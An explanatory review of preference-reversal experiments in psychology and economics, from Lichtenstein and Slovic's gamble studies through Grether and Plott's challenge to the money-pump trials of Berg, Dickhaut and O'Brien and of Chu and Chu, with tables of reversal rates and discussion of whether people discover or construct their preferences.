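# Preference reversal and money-pump experiments: Lichtenstein and Slovic, Grether and Plott, Chu and Chu

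## Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971): choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversal occurs when a person chooses one of two options and then puts a higher price on the other. Psychologists and economists have studied it mostly with simple gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic, two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, reported it in three experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Economists saw the finding as a threat to their theories, in which a choice and a price express the same preference. In 1979 Grether and Plott tried to explain it away and failed.

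The finding also provided a concrete case of a money pump, a cycle of trades that returns a person to their starting point with less money, even though each trade is acceptable by their stated preferences. Such cycles are the basis for coherence arguments, according to which an agent should, or will, satisfy the axioms of rational choice because violating them exposes it to losses. Writers on AI risk have applied these arguments to advanced AI systems. People who reverse their preferences are incoherent in a way that permits such a cycle, so experimenters can observe what happens when someone tries to exploit them.

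### Choice, price and expected utility

The 1971 paper opens with a pair of bets. One gives a .99 chance to win $4 and a .01 chance to lose $1. The other gives a .33 chance to win $16 and a .67 chance to lose $2. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

- First bet: .99 × $4 − .01 × $1 = $3.96 − $0.01 = $3.95
- Second bet: .33 × $16 − .67 × $2 = $5.28 − $1.34 = $3.94

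Each pair of bets in the experiments consists of a P bet, which has a high probability of winning a modest sum, and a $ bet, which has a lower probability of winning a larger sum. The two bets have about the same expected value.

Under expected utility theory, a person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. The theory allows a cautious person to choose the P bet and a person with a taste for large wins to choose the $ bet, but the choice constrains how they should price the bets. A minimum selling price is the smallest sum for which a person says they would give up a bet they own. The owner is indifferent between that sum and the bet, so the two have the same utility, and anyone who prefers the P bet to the $ bet should ask more money for it.

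Slovic's later review, *The Construction of Preference*, sets out the two conditions behind that reasoning. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet, then prices it at $3.90 and the $ bet at $6. If her prices and choices express the same preferences, then $3.90 is as good to her as the P bet, the P bet is better than the $ bet, and the $ bet is as good as $6. By transitivity, she prefers $3.90 to $6. Since she surely does not, at least one condition has failed. Her answers alone do not show which, and later experimenters designed tests to separate the two.

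A seller in a market has a reason to ask for more than an item is worth to them. The BDM procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, removes this incentive so that experimenters can learn what a bet is worth to its owner. The owner states a price, and then a chance device, such as a roulette wheel, produces an offer. If the offer equals or exceeds the stated price, the owner sells the bet for the amount of the offer, not the stated price. If the offer is lower, the owner keeps the bet and plays it.

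A seller might value a bet at exactly $4. If he asks $5 and the offer is $4.50, he plays the bet when he could have had $4.50. If he asks $3 and the offer is $3.50, he sells the bet for less than it is worth to him. Asking $4 avoids both mistakes, so under expected utility theory his best strategy is to state his true price.

### Why they expected reversals

The experiments tested a prediction from earlier work. In *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (2006, first published in 1968), Slovic and Lichtenstein described a simple gamble by four numbers: the probability of winning, the amount to win, the probability of losing and the amount to lose. They proposed that people attend to some of these more than others. They found that the probabilities mainly determined which gambles people chose and how attractive they rated them, while the amounts mainly determined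 the prices people put on them. For gambles that people liked, prices rose with the amount to win.

If that was right, when one bet has better odds (the P bet) and the other has a bigger prize (the $ bet), many people should choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. This is called a predicted reversal. An unpredicted reversal is choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the P bet. Both violate expected utility theory equally, so the rate of unpredicted reversals is useful for judging how many reversals come from mere inattention.

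### The three experiments

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between bets in pairs and marked on a four-step scale how strongly they preferred the one they picked. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and were asked to imagine owning a ticket to play each bet and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it. The students were paid for taking part but did not play the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported results for six pairs, with no bet appearing in more than one pair.

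The second experiment asked for buying prices, the most a person would pay to play a bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 74 students, paid by the hour, and reported results for 66 of them on 49 pairs of bets. They expected fewer reversals than with selling prices. People ask more when selling a bet than they offer when buying it, and Lichtenstein and Slovic thought this raised the prices of $ bets far more than those of P bets, since hardly anyone would ask much over $3.95 for a bet whose top prize is $4.

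In the third experiment, 14 male undergraduates individually played the bets on a roulette wheel for points that converted into winnings of between 80 cents and $8. It used the full BDM procedure, with up to 12 practice rounds. Each student went through the choices three times and the prices three times. Only the last round counted, and before it the experimenter reminded each student of his earlier answers and urged him to give his considered, binding judgment.

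The table gives the share of all responses that fell into each combination of choice and price.

| Experiment | Chose P bet, priced P bet higher | Chose P bet, priced $ bet higher (predicted reversal) | Chose $ bet, priced P bet higher (unpredicted reversal) | Chose $ bet, priced $ bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: selling prices, imaginary payoffs | 8.5% | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.9% |
| II: buying prices, imaginary payoffs | 26.1% | 27.1% | 12.7% | 34.1% |
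| III: selling prices, real play | 25.0% | 32.1% | 4.8% | 38.1% |

In the first experiment, students chose the two kinds of bet almost equally often but priced the $ bet higher 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose the P bet, pricing the $ bet higher. Indifference does not explain these reversals, because students who reversed had rated the strength of their preference at 3.10 out of 4 on average, against 3.06 for those whose prices agreed with their choices.

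Real stakes and careful instruction lowered the rate of predicted reversals but did not eliminate them. Six of the 14 students in the third experiment reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, and five more did so sometimes.

The buying-price results are weaker evidence against expected utility theory than the other two sets of results. A person who buys a bet is poorer by its price whether the bet wins or loses, so the utilities that determine a buying price differ slightly from those that determine a choice between bets that are free to play. With suitable utility curves, a reversal can therefore be consistent with the theory. Lichtenstein and Slovic conceded this in a footnote, but added that the theory still does not help explain why reversals were more common with selling prices, where they contradict the theory, than with buying prices, where they can be consistent with it.

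### Whether random error could produce the pattern

A mistake in either task can turn a consistent pair of answers into a reversal. To check whether mistakes alone could explain the reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic built a model with no other cause. In the model, a person truly prefers the P bet with probability p, which is the same in both tasks, but reports the wrong preference at one error rate when choosing and at another when pricing.

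Such a model can make one kind of reversal commoner than the other, but only if true preferences lean towards one of the bets and one task is more error-prone than the other. So the value of p matters, and the observed shares are enough to work it out. Call the four columns of the table a, b, c and d, from left to right. The model implies

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side reaches its maximum of .25 when p is one half. The three experiments gave values from .270 to .315, so no real value of p fits any of them exactly. The closest fit is one half, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, whatever the error rates. The observed frequencies were far from equal. McNemar's test, which compares two such frequencies, gave chi-squared values of 338.27, 167.29 and 15.61, all significant at the .01 level. In the third and smallest experiment, the shares correspond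 to 27 predicted reversals and 4 unpredicted ones.

The test treats all responses as independent although each student gave several, so the very large values for the first two experiments overstate the certainty. Counting students instead of responses supports the same conclusion. Even with buying prices, where the effect was weakest, 46 of the 66 students made predicted reversals at a higher rate than unpredicted ones.

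*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) later used the design outside the laboratory, with a computer display and a roulette wheel on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. A professional dealer served as experimenter, and 44 volunteers, including several casino dealers, completed 53 games with their own money. On favourable bets, players who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal, which was not predicted, occurred after only 10% of $ bet choices.

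The casino game also included bets with negative expected value, which players could pay to avoid. These bets tested whether the earlier results arose because people ask high prices in the hope of gaining by it or because they would rather play than sell. Either motive should work against the predicted effect when the bets are unfavourable. Yet of the players who chose the $ bet from an unfavourable pair, 76% then priced it as the worse of the two. This result is based on about two-thirds of the responses, because the experimenters excluded pairs in which a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

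### Starting from the amount to win

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people set prices. Because a price is a sum of money, a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win, then adjusts downward for the chance of not winning and the possible loss. Probabilities are hard to convert into dollars, so the adjustment is rough, and it tends to be too small.

This hardly matters for the P bet of the opening pair, because the starting point of $4 is close to the expected value of $3.95. For the $ bet, the starting point is $16 and the expected value is $3.94, so someone who moves three-quarters of the way from one to the other still sets a price of about $7. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below expected value for P bets and $3.56 above it for $ bets.

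Some students subtracted a fixed amount from the prize. Others multiplied the prize by the probability of winning and ignored the loss. This second method alone produces a higher price for the $ bet ($5.28) than for the P bet ($3.96).

A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. They can compare odds with odds and loss with loss, and may use any of several strategies. Lichtenstein and Slovic admitted that the mechanism of choice was not clear to them, and their account of it is much less detailed than their account of pricing.

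The second experiment best supported the idea that people use different information when choosing and pricing bets, because its 49 pairs varied enough to show what affected each response. The amount by which the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's correlated .55 with the number of students who priced the $ bet higher, but was uncorrelated (−.03) with the number who chose the P bet. The size of the losses affected choices but had no comparable effect on prices. Students chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger loss, and 34% of the time when the P bet did.

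### The money pump in the interview

After the third experiment, the experimenters interviewed the 11 students who had made predicted reversals and tried to talk them out of the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic released a transcript of Sarah Lichtenstein's interview with one of them. His $ bet gave 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points and 25 in 36 to lose 150. His P bet gave 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points and 1 in 36 to lose 100. He had chosen the P bet all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the $ bet and 400 for the P bet.

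Told that this was contradictory, he was untroubled. He would take the P bet every time, he said, and had priced it at 400 because he could not go any higher. So Lichtenstein walked him through a series of trades, starting with both bets in her hands:

1. He pays her 550 points for the $ bet, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He swaps the $ bet for the P bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells her the P bet for 401 points, one more than his own price.

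She holds both bets again, and he is down 550 − 401 = 149 points without having played either bet. He agreed to each step, though he remarked after the second that he was losing money. Because his preferences were unchanged, she could repeat the trades at the same prices, and he would lose another 149 points each round.

He conceded that his answers were inconsistent but could not find one he wanted to change. To escape the cycle by repricing, he would have had to lower his price for the $ bet to 399 points or less. He said he would be doing that "just to make myself look rational", since he would not really sell the bet for so little. He would not be happier playing the $ bet either, and he still preferred the P bet when the conversation ended.

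Of the 11 students, 6 changed one or more answers after only a little persuasion, and 3 changed only after hearing about the money pump. The other 2 refused to change anything and insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. It is hard to tell how far the students who changed their answers were convinced and how far they gave in to pressure, because the interviewer became more directive the longer a student held out.

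The trades were also hypothetical. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien carried out such cycles on inconsistent subjects in 1985, as Slovic notes, and Chu and Chu did so for real money in 1990. The first step also went beyond what the student had stated. He had named 550 points as his price for selling the $ bet, but the pump required him to buy it at that price. He agreed, but the second experiment suggests that many people would not. When students in that experiment named buying prices, their average for the $ bets fell to 4 cents below expected value, so a pump could extract far less from them.

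Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call the behaviour irrational. They followed the psychologist Amos Tversky, who had faced the same question in 1969 after leading subjects into intransitive choices. On this view, nobody can judge a strategy irrational without comparing the losses from its errors with the effort a better strategy would take. Pricing a gamble exactly is hard, and a rough method saves effort and may give results not much worse than the best available. Because the two bets in a pair have nearly the same expected value, a person who ends up with the "wrong" one loses almost nothing on average.

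The errors lead to losses when an opponent knows about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that people who rely on such shortcuts assume the world is not designed to take advantage of them, and their experiments were designed to do that. The student in the transcript lost 149 points to an interviewer who knew his choice and both his prices and used them to make each offer.

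## Grether and Plott (1979): an attempt to explain the reversals away

Economists had reasons to distrust the 1971 experiments. Most of the students had no money at stake, and the rest earned points whose dollar value they learned only at the end. David Grether and Charles Plott, economists at the California Institute of Technology, suspected that flaws like these had produced the reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

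They began by deriving the rule that reversals break, under which a person must put the higher price on the bet she prefers. Suppose she has wealth w and prefers bet A to bet B, and write k(A) and k(B) for the sums that are exactly as good to her as owning each bet. With ≻ for "is better than" and ~ for "is as good as":

w + k(A) ~ w with bet A ≻ w with bet B ~ w + k(B)

Given transitivity, k(A) must be the larger sum.

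The argument does not use probabilities, so a genuine reversal would count against far more than expected utility theory. Grether and Plott thought it might mean that people do not optimise anything, even in the simplest choices. But the derivation assumes that her wealth is the same in both tasks, that she is not merely indifferent between the bets, and that the price she states is her true k. If any of these assumptions failed in the 1971 experiments, the reversals would not contradict economic theory.

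### Thirteen explanations and two experiments

Grether and Plott listed 13 possible explanations. Three came from economics: subjects had too little incentive to answer carefully, their attitude to risk changed as they won or lost money during the session, or they were indifferent and chose arbitrarily.

Six of the explanations were psychological. Subjects might haggle out of habit when asked for a selling price, or misjudge the odds. Two of Tversky's theories described people as comparing options one feature at a time. Careful thought might take more effort than it was worth. Or people might process information differently depending on the form of answer they had to give, which was Lichtenstein and Slovic's own view.

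The remaining four explanations concerned the earlier experiments. The subjects may have been confused or unsophisticated, or reversals may have been too rare to matter. The last explanation was that the experimenters were psychologists, and subjects may have suspected them of deception.

The first experiment used six pairs of bets from the 1971 study. In one pair, the P bet gave 35 chances in 36 to win $4 and 1 in 36 to lose $1, while the $ bet gave 11 chances in 36 to win $16 and 25 in 36 to lose $1.50. One group received a flat $7. The other played or sold bets for real money under the BDM procedure, so comparing the groups would show the effect of incentives.

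To keep wealth constant, the experimenters drew one of each paid subject's 18 decisions at the end and carried out only that one. Subjects could also declare themselves indifferent, though they hardly ever did. They made choices on three pairs before pricing the 12 bets and on the other three afterwards, so that any shift in their answers during the session would show. Grether and Plott recruited subjects from economics and political science classes and told them it was an economics experiment.

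The reversals remained with and without real incentives. In the flat-payment group, subjects chose the P bet 127 times and priced the $ bet higher in 71 of those cases (56%). They chose the $ bet 130 times and made the unpredicted reversal, pricing the P bet higher, in only 14 (11%). Subjects with real incentives reversed on 69 of 99 choices of the P bet (70%) and 22 of 174 choices of the $ bet (13%).

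The second experiment tested whether haggling explained the reversals. Some subjects gave selling prices as before. Others were asked, with no mention of selling, for the exact dollar amount that would leave them indifferent between the money and the bet. If the word "sell" had caused the high prices, this wording should have removed most of the reversals, but the rate hardly changed.

The only one of the 13 explanations that survived was Lichtenstein and Slovic's proposal that people use information differently when they choose than when they price. Grether and Plott found it unsatisfying because it allows a person's preferences to depend on how someone asks about them. They did not recommend that economists give up preference theory, since they knew of no other theory that applied as broadly.

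### Whether incentives made reversals stronger

The rise from 56% to 70% led Grether and Plott to conclude that real money made the phenomenon stronger. Braga's (2003) University of Nottingham review, *Preference Reversal*, showed that this conclusion depends on the denominator used to calculate the reversal rate. Grether and Plott divided predicted reversals by choices of the P bet, but one can also divide by all choices or by the cases in which the subject priced the $ bet higher. The table gives all three rates. It leaves out ties, so its first row differs slightly from the percentages above.

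| Reversals as a share of | Predicted, flat payment | Predicted, incentives | Unpredicted, flat payment | Unpredicted, incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the same bet | 59.2% | 72.6% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| All choices | 29.0% | 26.4% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| Cases with the same price ranking | 39.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% | 45.8% |

Paid subjects chose the P bet in 36.3% of cases, compared with 49.0% for unpaid subjects. Predicted reversals fell only slightly as a share of all choices, so they became a larger share of P bet choices. When reversals are measured against price rankings instead, the usual asymmetry between predicted and unpredicted reversals disappears.

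The claim that incentives strengthened reversals is therefore not well supported. But paid subjects still reversed their preferences, whichever denominator is used to calculate the reversal rate. They chose the P bet in 36.3% of cases and priced it higher in only 18.3%, while consistent subjects would have done both equally often.

The random-error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected for their own data fits the paid group if 12% of true preferences favour the P bet and subjects report the wrong preference 32% of the time when choosing but only 8% when pricing. This fit is weak evidence for the model, which has three free parameters and only three independent shares to match. The model also requires people to make four times as many mistakes when choosing between two bets as when ranking them by price, although choosing looks like the easier task. For the flat-payment group, no possible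 error rates give an exact fit. Braga still considered it an open question how far the pattern departs from what randomness could produce. Later experiments that repeated the same choices gave much better evidence on this.

Two replications in 1982 raised the stakes or made them more noticeable. According to Braga, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel offered larger rewards and found predicted reversals in 45% of P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's data. Reilly put each subject's money on the desk at the start and told some subjects the expected values of the bets. Reversals became less frequent but remained common.

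### What a reversal cost the subject

In 1994 the economist Glenn Harrison objected that even the paid subjects had almost nothing to lose by being inconsistent. He calculated from Reilly's data that inconsistency cost them 0.64 cents per decision on average, and he found a similar figure in his own replication of Grether and Plott. Each decision had a 1 in 18 chance of counting, so the average cost was about 12 cents when one did count, for bets with expected values between $1.67 and $3.85.

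The cost is small because of how the BDM procedure works. Suppose a woman asks $5 for a $ bet that is worth $3 to her. She loses only if the random offer falls between $3 and $5. With offers spread evenly from zero to $9.99, that happens about one time in five, and she then forgoes $1 on average. Her expected loss is about 20 cents if the experimenter draws that decision, and about 1 cent before the draw.

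Braga replied that nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a subject. If a subject priced the P bet at $3 and chose it over the $ bet, then on Harrison's assumptions the $ bet is worth less than $3 to her, but it could be worth much less. If it is worth $1, she has overpriced it by $4 instead of $2, which raises the expected cost from 20 cents to 80 cents. Braga suspected that Harrison had computed only the minimum cost. Harrison also counted consistent answers as costless, although someone can misprice both bets and still rank them correctly.

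Harrison's experiments with higher costs gave mixed support to his argument. When he made the expected value of the P bet $1 higher than that of the $ bet, reversals of both kinds fell from 45% of choices to 10%. But as Braga pointed out, that dollar was 26% to 79% of the $ bet's expected value, and if one bet is sufficiently better than the other, people will both choose it and price it higher. When Harrison instead halved the range of random offers, which doubles the cost of any mispricing, subjects reversed about as often as before.

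Low stakes can explain why people are careless, but carelessness alone does not explain why they so consistently overprice the $ bet. Braga thought subjects were more likely to have missed the cost of overpricing than to have noticed it and judged it too small. If so, immediate feedback on each decision should reduce overpricing more than a higher expected cost would.

### Defending stable preferences

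During the 1980s, theorists tried to show that people with stable preferences could produce reversals. To do so, they had to give up one of the standard axioms.

Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, which they applied to reversals in 1983, does not require preferences to be transitive. The satisfaction a person gets from an outcome depends on what the rejected option would have paid. Winning $4 on the P bet is less pleasant if the same draw would have won $16 on the $ bet. Because the comparison changes with the alternative, preferences can form a cycle. In an example that Braga works through, a person prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to $3.80 in cash, and $3.80 to the P bet. Such a person will truthfully price the $ bet above $3.80 and the P bet below it.

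Regret theory cannot be the whole explanation. Under the theory, anyone who prefers a P bet with a top prize of $4 to the $ bet must also prefer a certain $4 to the $ bet. This rules out reversals in which the subject prices the $ bet above $4, but many subjects stated such prices.

Other theorists kept transitivity and gave up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a preference between two lotteries does not depend on the parts they share. Both of Grether and Plott's payment methods rely on this axiom. Holt argued in 1986 that when the experimenter pays for one decision drawn at random, the session becomes a single large lottery. If independence fails, a subject's best answer to one question can depend on her answers to the others, so her choice between two bets may differ from the one she would make if it were the only question.

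Karni and Safra showed in 1987 that the BDM procedure has a similar problem even when it is the only task. Stating a price turns the bet into a new lottery, which pays either the bet or one of the offers above that price. In their example, a person with transitive preferences values the P bet at $3.07 and the $ bet at $3.04, so she chooses the P bet. But her best asking prices under BDM are $3.43 for the P bet and $4.33 for the $ bet. Her answers look like a reversal, although her preferences between the bets and cash are consistent.

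These arguments showed only that such preferences were possible. To find out whether these preferences caused the reversals, experimenters needed a method of payment that did not depend on independence and a way to observe intransitive choices directly.

### Separating the causes with a sum of cash

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, replaced the BDM procedure with a rule under which a subject had equal chances of playing the bet she had chosen or the bet she had priced higher. Only the order of the prices now mattered. Either kind of reversal gave the subject an even chance of playing each bet, so a failure of independence gave no reason to expect one kind more often than the other. Predicted reversals still made up 45% of responses and unpredicted ones 4%. Most subjects played for imaginary money, but a control group in which some would play for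 real money gave similar results.

To test transitivity, the experimenters added a fixed cash sum, X, and asked subjects to choose between X and each bet. The test was informative when a subject had chosen the P bet over the $ bet but had priced the $ bet above X and the P bet below it. If she also chose the $ bet over X, and X over the P bet, her choices agreed with her prices but formed a cycle, so her preferences were intransitive. If she chose X over the $ bet, she violated procedure invariance, because she had priced that bet above X.

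About half of the predicted reversals met these conditions, which gave 620 patterns to diagnose.

| Choices involving X | Diagnosis | Share of the 620 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet over X, X over P bet | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| X over both bets | $ bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| Both bets over X | P bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| P bet over X, X over $ bet | $ bet overpriced and P bet underpriced | 18.4% |

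In 83.9% of the patterns, the subject overpriced the $ bet, meaning they priced it too high to agree with their choices. Tversky and colleagues concluded that reversals come mainly from a failure of procedure invariance, and that people give the amount to win more weight when pricing bets than when choosing between them.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, accepted most of this diagnosis but had two reservations about the method. First, only the order of the prices affected what subjects received. Subjects therefore had no incentive to state accurate amounts, which makes it risky to say they overpriced anything. Second, a preset X detects intransitive preferences only if it falls within the range where a particular person's choices form a cycle.

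### When people choose differently each time

People also often answer the same question differently on different occasions, which can make transitive preferences look intransitive. Loomes and Pogrebna give an example of 100 people who are equally likely to choose either of two bets and who, on average, value both at the same sum of cash. Each has a 27% chance of still choosing the $ bet over a somewhat larger sum, but only a 7% chance of still choosing the P bet, because their valuations of the $ bet vary more. The chance of a cycle in the direction of a predicted reversal is then .5 × .27 × .93, or about 12.6%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is .5 × .07 × .73, or about 2.6%. In experiments by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden that used only choices, 13.9% of sets of three choices formed cycles in the expected direction and 2.9% in the other. Random variation could produce an asymmetry of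 about that size, which weakens some of the evidence for regret theory.

To get around the problem, Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same questions repeatedly. In their second experiment, 184 people compared a P bet (an 80% chance of £12) and a $ bet (a 25% chance of £50) with sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for each sum. The sum at which a person switched from the bet to the cash showed how much they valued the bet when choosing. They also chose between the two bets eight times and valued each directly four times, using a slider and a BDM payment rule. The slider instructions avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling.

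When the experimenters inferred values from the repeated choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the predicted direction. When they used the same people's direct valuations, there were 117 predicted reversals and 1 unpredicted. The average value of the $ bet was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 on the slider, and the average value of the P bet was £8.18 and £8.87. People therefore overvalued both bets relative to their choices, whereas Tversky and colleagues had found some underpricing of the P bet.

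These results make it hard to attribute the reversals to erratic choices. Of the 117 people who made predicted reversals, 102 chose the P bet all eight times. 85 people chose it every time while valuing the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet could pay. Cycles in choice were rare, so intransitivity can explain only a small part of the effect with these gambles. It may matter more for delayed payments, where people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. For those, *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* reports substantial intransitivity, as well as overvaluation, and disputes the 1990 diagnosis.

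Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's decisions and found that both noise and overpricing play a role. Choices that led to reversals took longer than others, as one would expect if they were close calls that an inflated price could easily contradict. Some variation is intentional, however. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, built a reversal experiment to measure how often people deliberately leave a choice to chance because they cannot make up their minds. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, studied lottery choices but did not test reversals. They found that people randomised more when salient features of the lotteries conflicted, as those of a P bet and a $ bet do, and that neither the difficulty of the task nor mental load explained this.

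Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested how much of the pattern random choice could explain when people answered in probabilities instead of money. Their 60 subjects gave money prices for some bets. In another task, they received a sum of cash and stated what chance of winning a given prize would be just as good. With money prices, predicted reversals made up 45.0% of the possible cases and unpredicted ones 2.7%. With probabilities, the figures were 17.0% and 10.3%. A model of random choice, fitted to each subject, came fairly close to the results for probabilities, at 22.9% and 9.6%. For money prices, it gave about 20% of each kind and so failed to reproduce the large gap between them.

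When subjects answered in probabilities, they more often valued a bet above another that had the same prize and a better chance of winning it, so they were not more rational. Collins and James point out that reversals become rarer whenever the valuation task matches the choice task better, even if people make more mistakes when valuing the bets.

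## Chu and Chu (1990): money pumps played for real

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran the money pump with real money in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985). None of the experiments described above made people pay directly for contradicting themselves, since the losses in Sarah Lichtenstein's interview were hypothetical.

According to Braga's review, Chu and Chu's subjects went through Grether and Plott's first experiment twice, with real incentives. Some did nothing else. The experimenters told the others only that they might have to make any trade consistent with their answers. After the 18 decisions of the first run, and before the second, the experimenters took each of these subjects through one losing cycle for every pair on which she had reversed. The trades were the same as in the interview, so a subject who had chosen the P bet but priced it at $3 and the $ bet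 at $5 lost $2 of her initial $7.

| Group | Reversals per subject, first run | Reversals per subject, second run | Average price gap in a reversal, first run | Average price gap in a reversal, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

The number of reversals fell by a third among subjects who had been through the pump and by a ninth among the others. This is weak evidence on its own, because the first group started with more reversals and the two groups finished with almost the same number. The evidence is stronger when the price gaps are included. One cycle takes the whole gap between the two prices, so the gap times the number of reversals is the amount a pump could take from an average subject. That amount fell by 64% in the group that faced the pump, from $7.91 to $2.83, and by 37% in the other group,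 from $9.05 to $5.73.

The design shared the interview's flaw of making subjects buy the $ bet at a price they had named for selling it. A subject who foresaw this had a reason to state lower prices than the BDM instructions required. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien therefore ran further treatments, with and without the pump, using a pricing method that did not give subjects conflicting instructions. The results were much the same, and the table combines both methods.

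### Repeating a pair until the answers agreed

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, removed everything except the pump. Each subject worked through three pairs of bets as follows:

1. She looks at one pair, says which bet she prefers and states a "fair" price for each.
2. If her prices agree with her preference, she moves on to the next pair.
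3. If they do not, the experimenter takes her through one losing cycle for real money.
4. She then answers the same pair again, and loses money again each time her answers conflict.

Subjects knew from the start that they might have to make any trade their answers implied. The fair price applied to both buying and selling, so nobody could object that they had named it only as a seller. Each refusal to change an answer cost the subject money, whereas two of the students interviewed in 1971 had refused and lost nothing.

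Braga's review gives results for 83 subjects, 29 of whom reversed on the first pair. Those 29 needed an average of 1.7 rounds of trading before their answers agreed. The table shows how these 29 and the other subjects did on the remaining pairs.

| Subjects | Reversed on first pair | Reversed on second pair | Reversed on third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 who reversed on the first pair | 29 | 5 | 0 |
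| 11 who first reversed on the second pair | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 43 who reversed on neither | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All 83 | 29 | 16 | 7 |

By the third pair, only 1 of the 40 subjects who had already lost money reversed again, while 6 of the 43 who had never lost any reversed. The first group's consistency is more striking because they had already shown they were prone to reversing. Knowing they would have to trade did not make all the subjects consistent, since 46 of the 83 reversed at least once.

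### Whether subjects learned their preferences or how to avoid losses

Economists disagree about what people learn from such losses. In 1996 Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback before their answers reflect them, so the money pump corrects mistakes. Slovic defends the opposing view in his review, arguing that people construct preferences while answering, so a subject may have no true price to discover.

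Chu and Chu's results fit both views, because their subjects never played the bets. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. After losing $2, she can lower the price of the $ bet to $4, raise the price of the P bet to $6 or say that she prefers the $ bet. Each change stops the losses, whatever she thinks of the bets. She could even price both at $1. Braga concluded that we can learn little from the experiment about whether markets reduce reversals, since subjects' preferences between the bets didn't affect what they received.

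Better evidence comes from tasks in which subjects no longer face a penalty for inconsistency. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who had learned to be consistent when money-pumped also stopped reversing their preferences in hypothetical tasks. Some of the hypothetical lotteries offered environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Subjects became consistent mainly by lowering their valuations of the $ bet.

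In 2007, Cherry and Shogren obtained the same effects without taking any money, by explaining the pump with hypothetical examples (reported in Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*). After either a real or a hypothetical pump, people also put lower values on low-probability lotteries presented singly rather than in pairs.

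The lower prices give some support to the discovery view, because overpricing of the $ bet is the main cause of reversals. A subject who wanted only to make her answers consistent could have changed her choice instead of lowering her price. But subjects may have adopted a rule of thumb, such as asking less for long shots. The results for single lotteries fit that explanation well, since a subject pricing one lottery has no contradiction to remove.

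Whether lower prices are better depends on what distorted them. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers a model in which people have stable preferences but misprice bets that are hard to compare with money. One of its examples pairs a 19% chance of $23.50 with a 94% chance of $4.75. Both have an expected value of about $4.47, but the first is harder to compare with cash, so its price is more distorted. If the model is right, lowering the price of the $ bet brings it closer to the preference the person's choice already expresses. The model also implies that experimenters can remove reversals without any penalty by changing what people compare the bets with.

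Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz also defend stable preferences in *The Impact of Truth-Revealing Monetary Incentives*. They reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when subjects had an incentive to answer truthfully, stable preferences with random error explained the data as well as any model could. But their evidence is about aggregate choices and prices, so it cannot show that a particular subject's revised price is her true one.

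People can also become more consistent while setting worse prices. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Kim and Hoffman, 2018), 42 students watched 10 draws of each bet before they chose or priced anything, while 35 others went straight to the decisions. Neither group faced a money pump. Among students who chose the P bet, the rate of predicted reversals was 27% for those who had watched the draws and 56% for the rest.

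The students who had watched the draws and chosen the P bet priced it at $5.16 on average, although it could pay at most $4. They priced the $ bet at $4.41 on average. In the comparison group, students who chose the P bet priced it at $3.94 on average and the $ bet at $4.26. Kim and Hoffman suggest that watching the draws stopped people from exaggerating the P bet's 1 in 36 chance of a loss, but that cannot justify a price above the top prize. The samples were small, and across all subjects the effect on the P bet's price was not statistically significant.

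### Whether ordinary markets teach the same lesson

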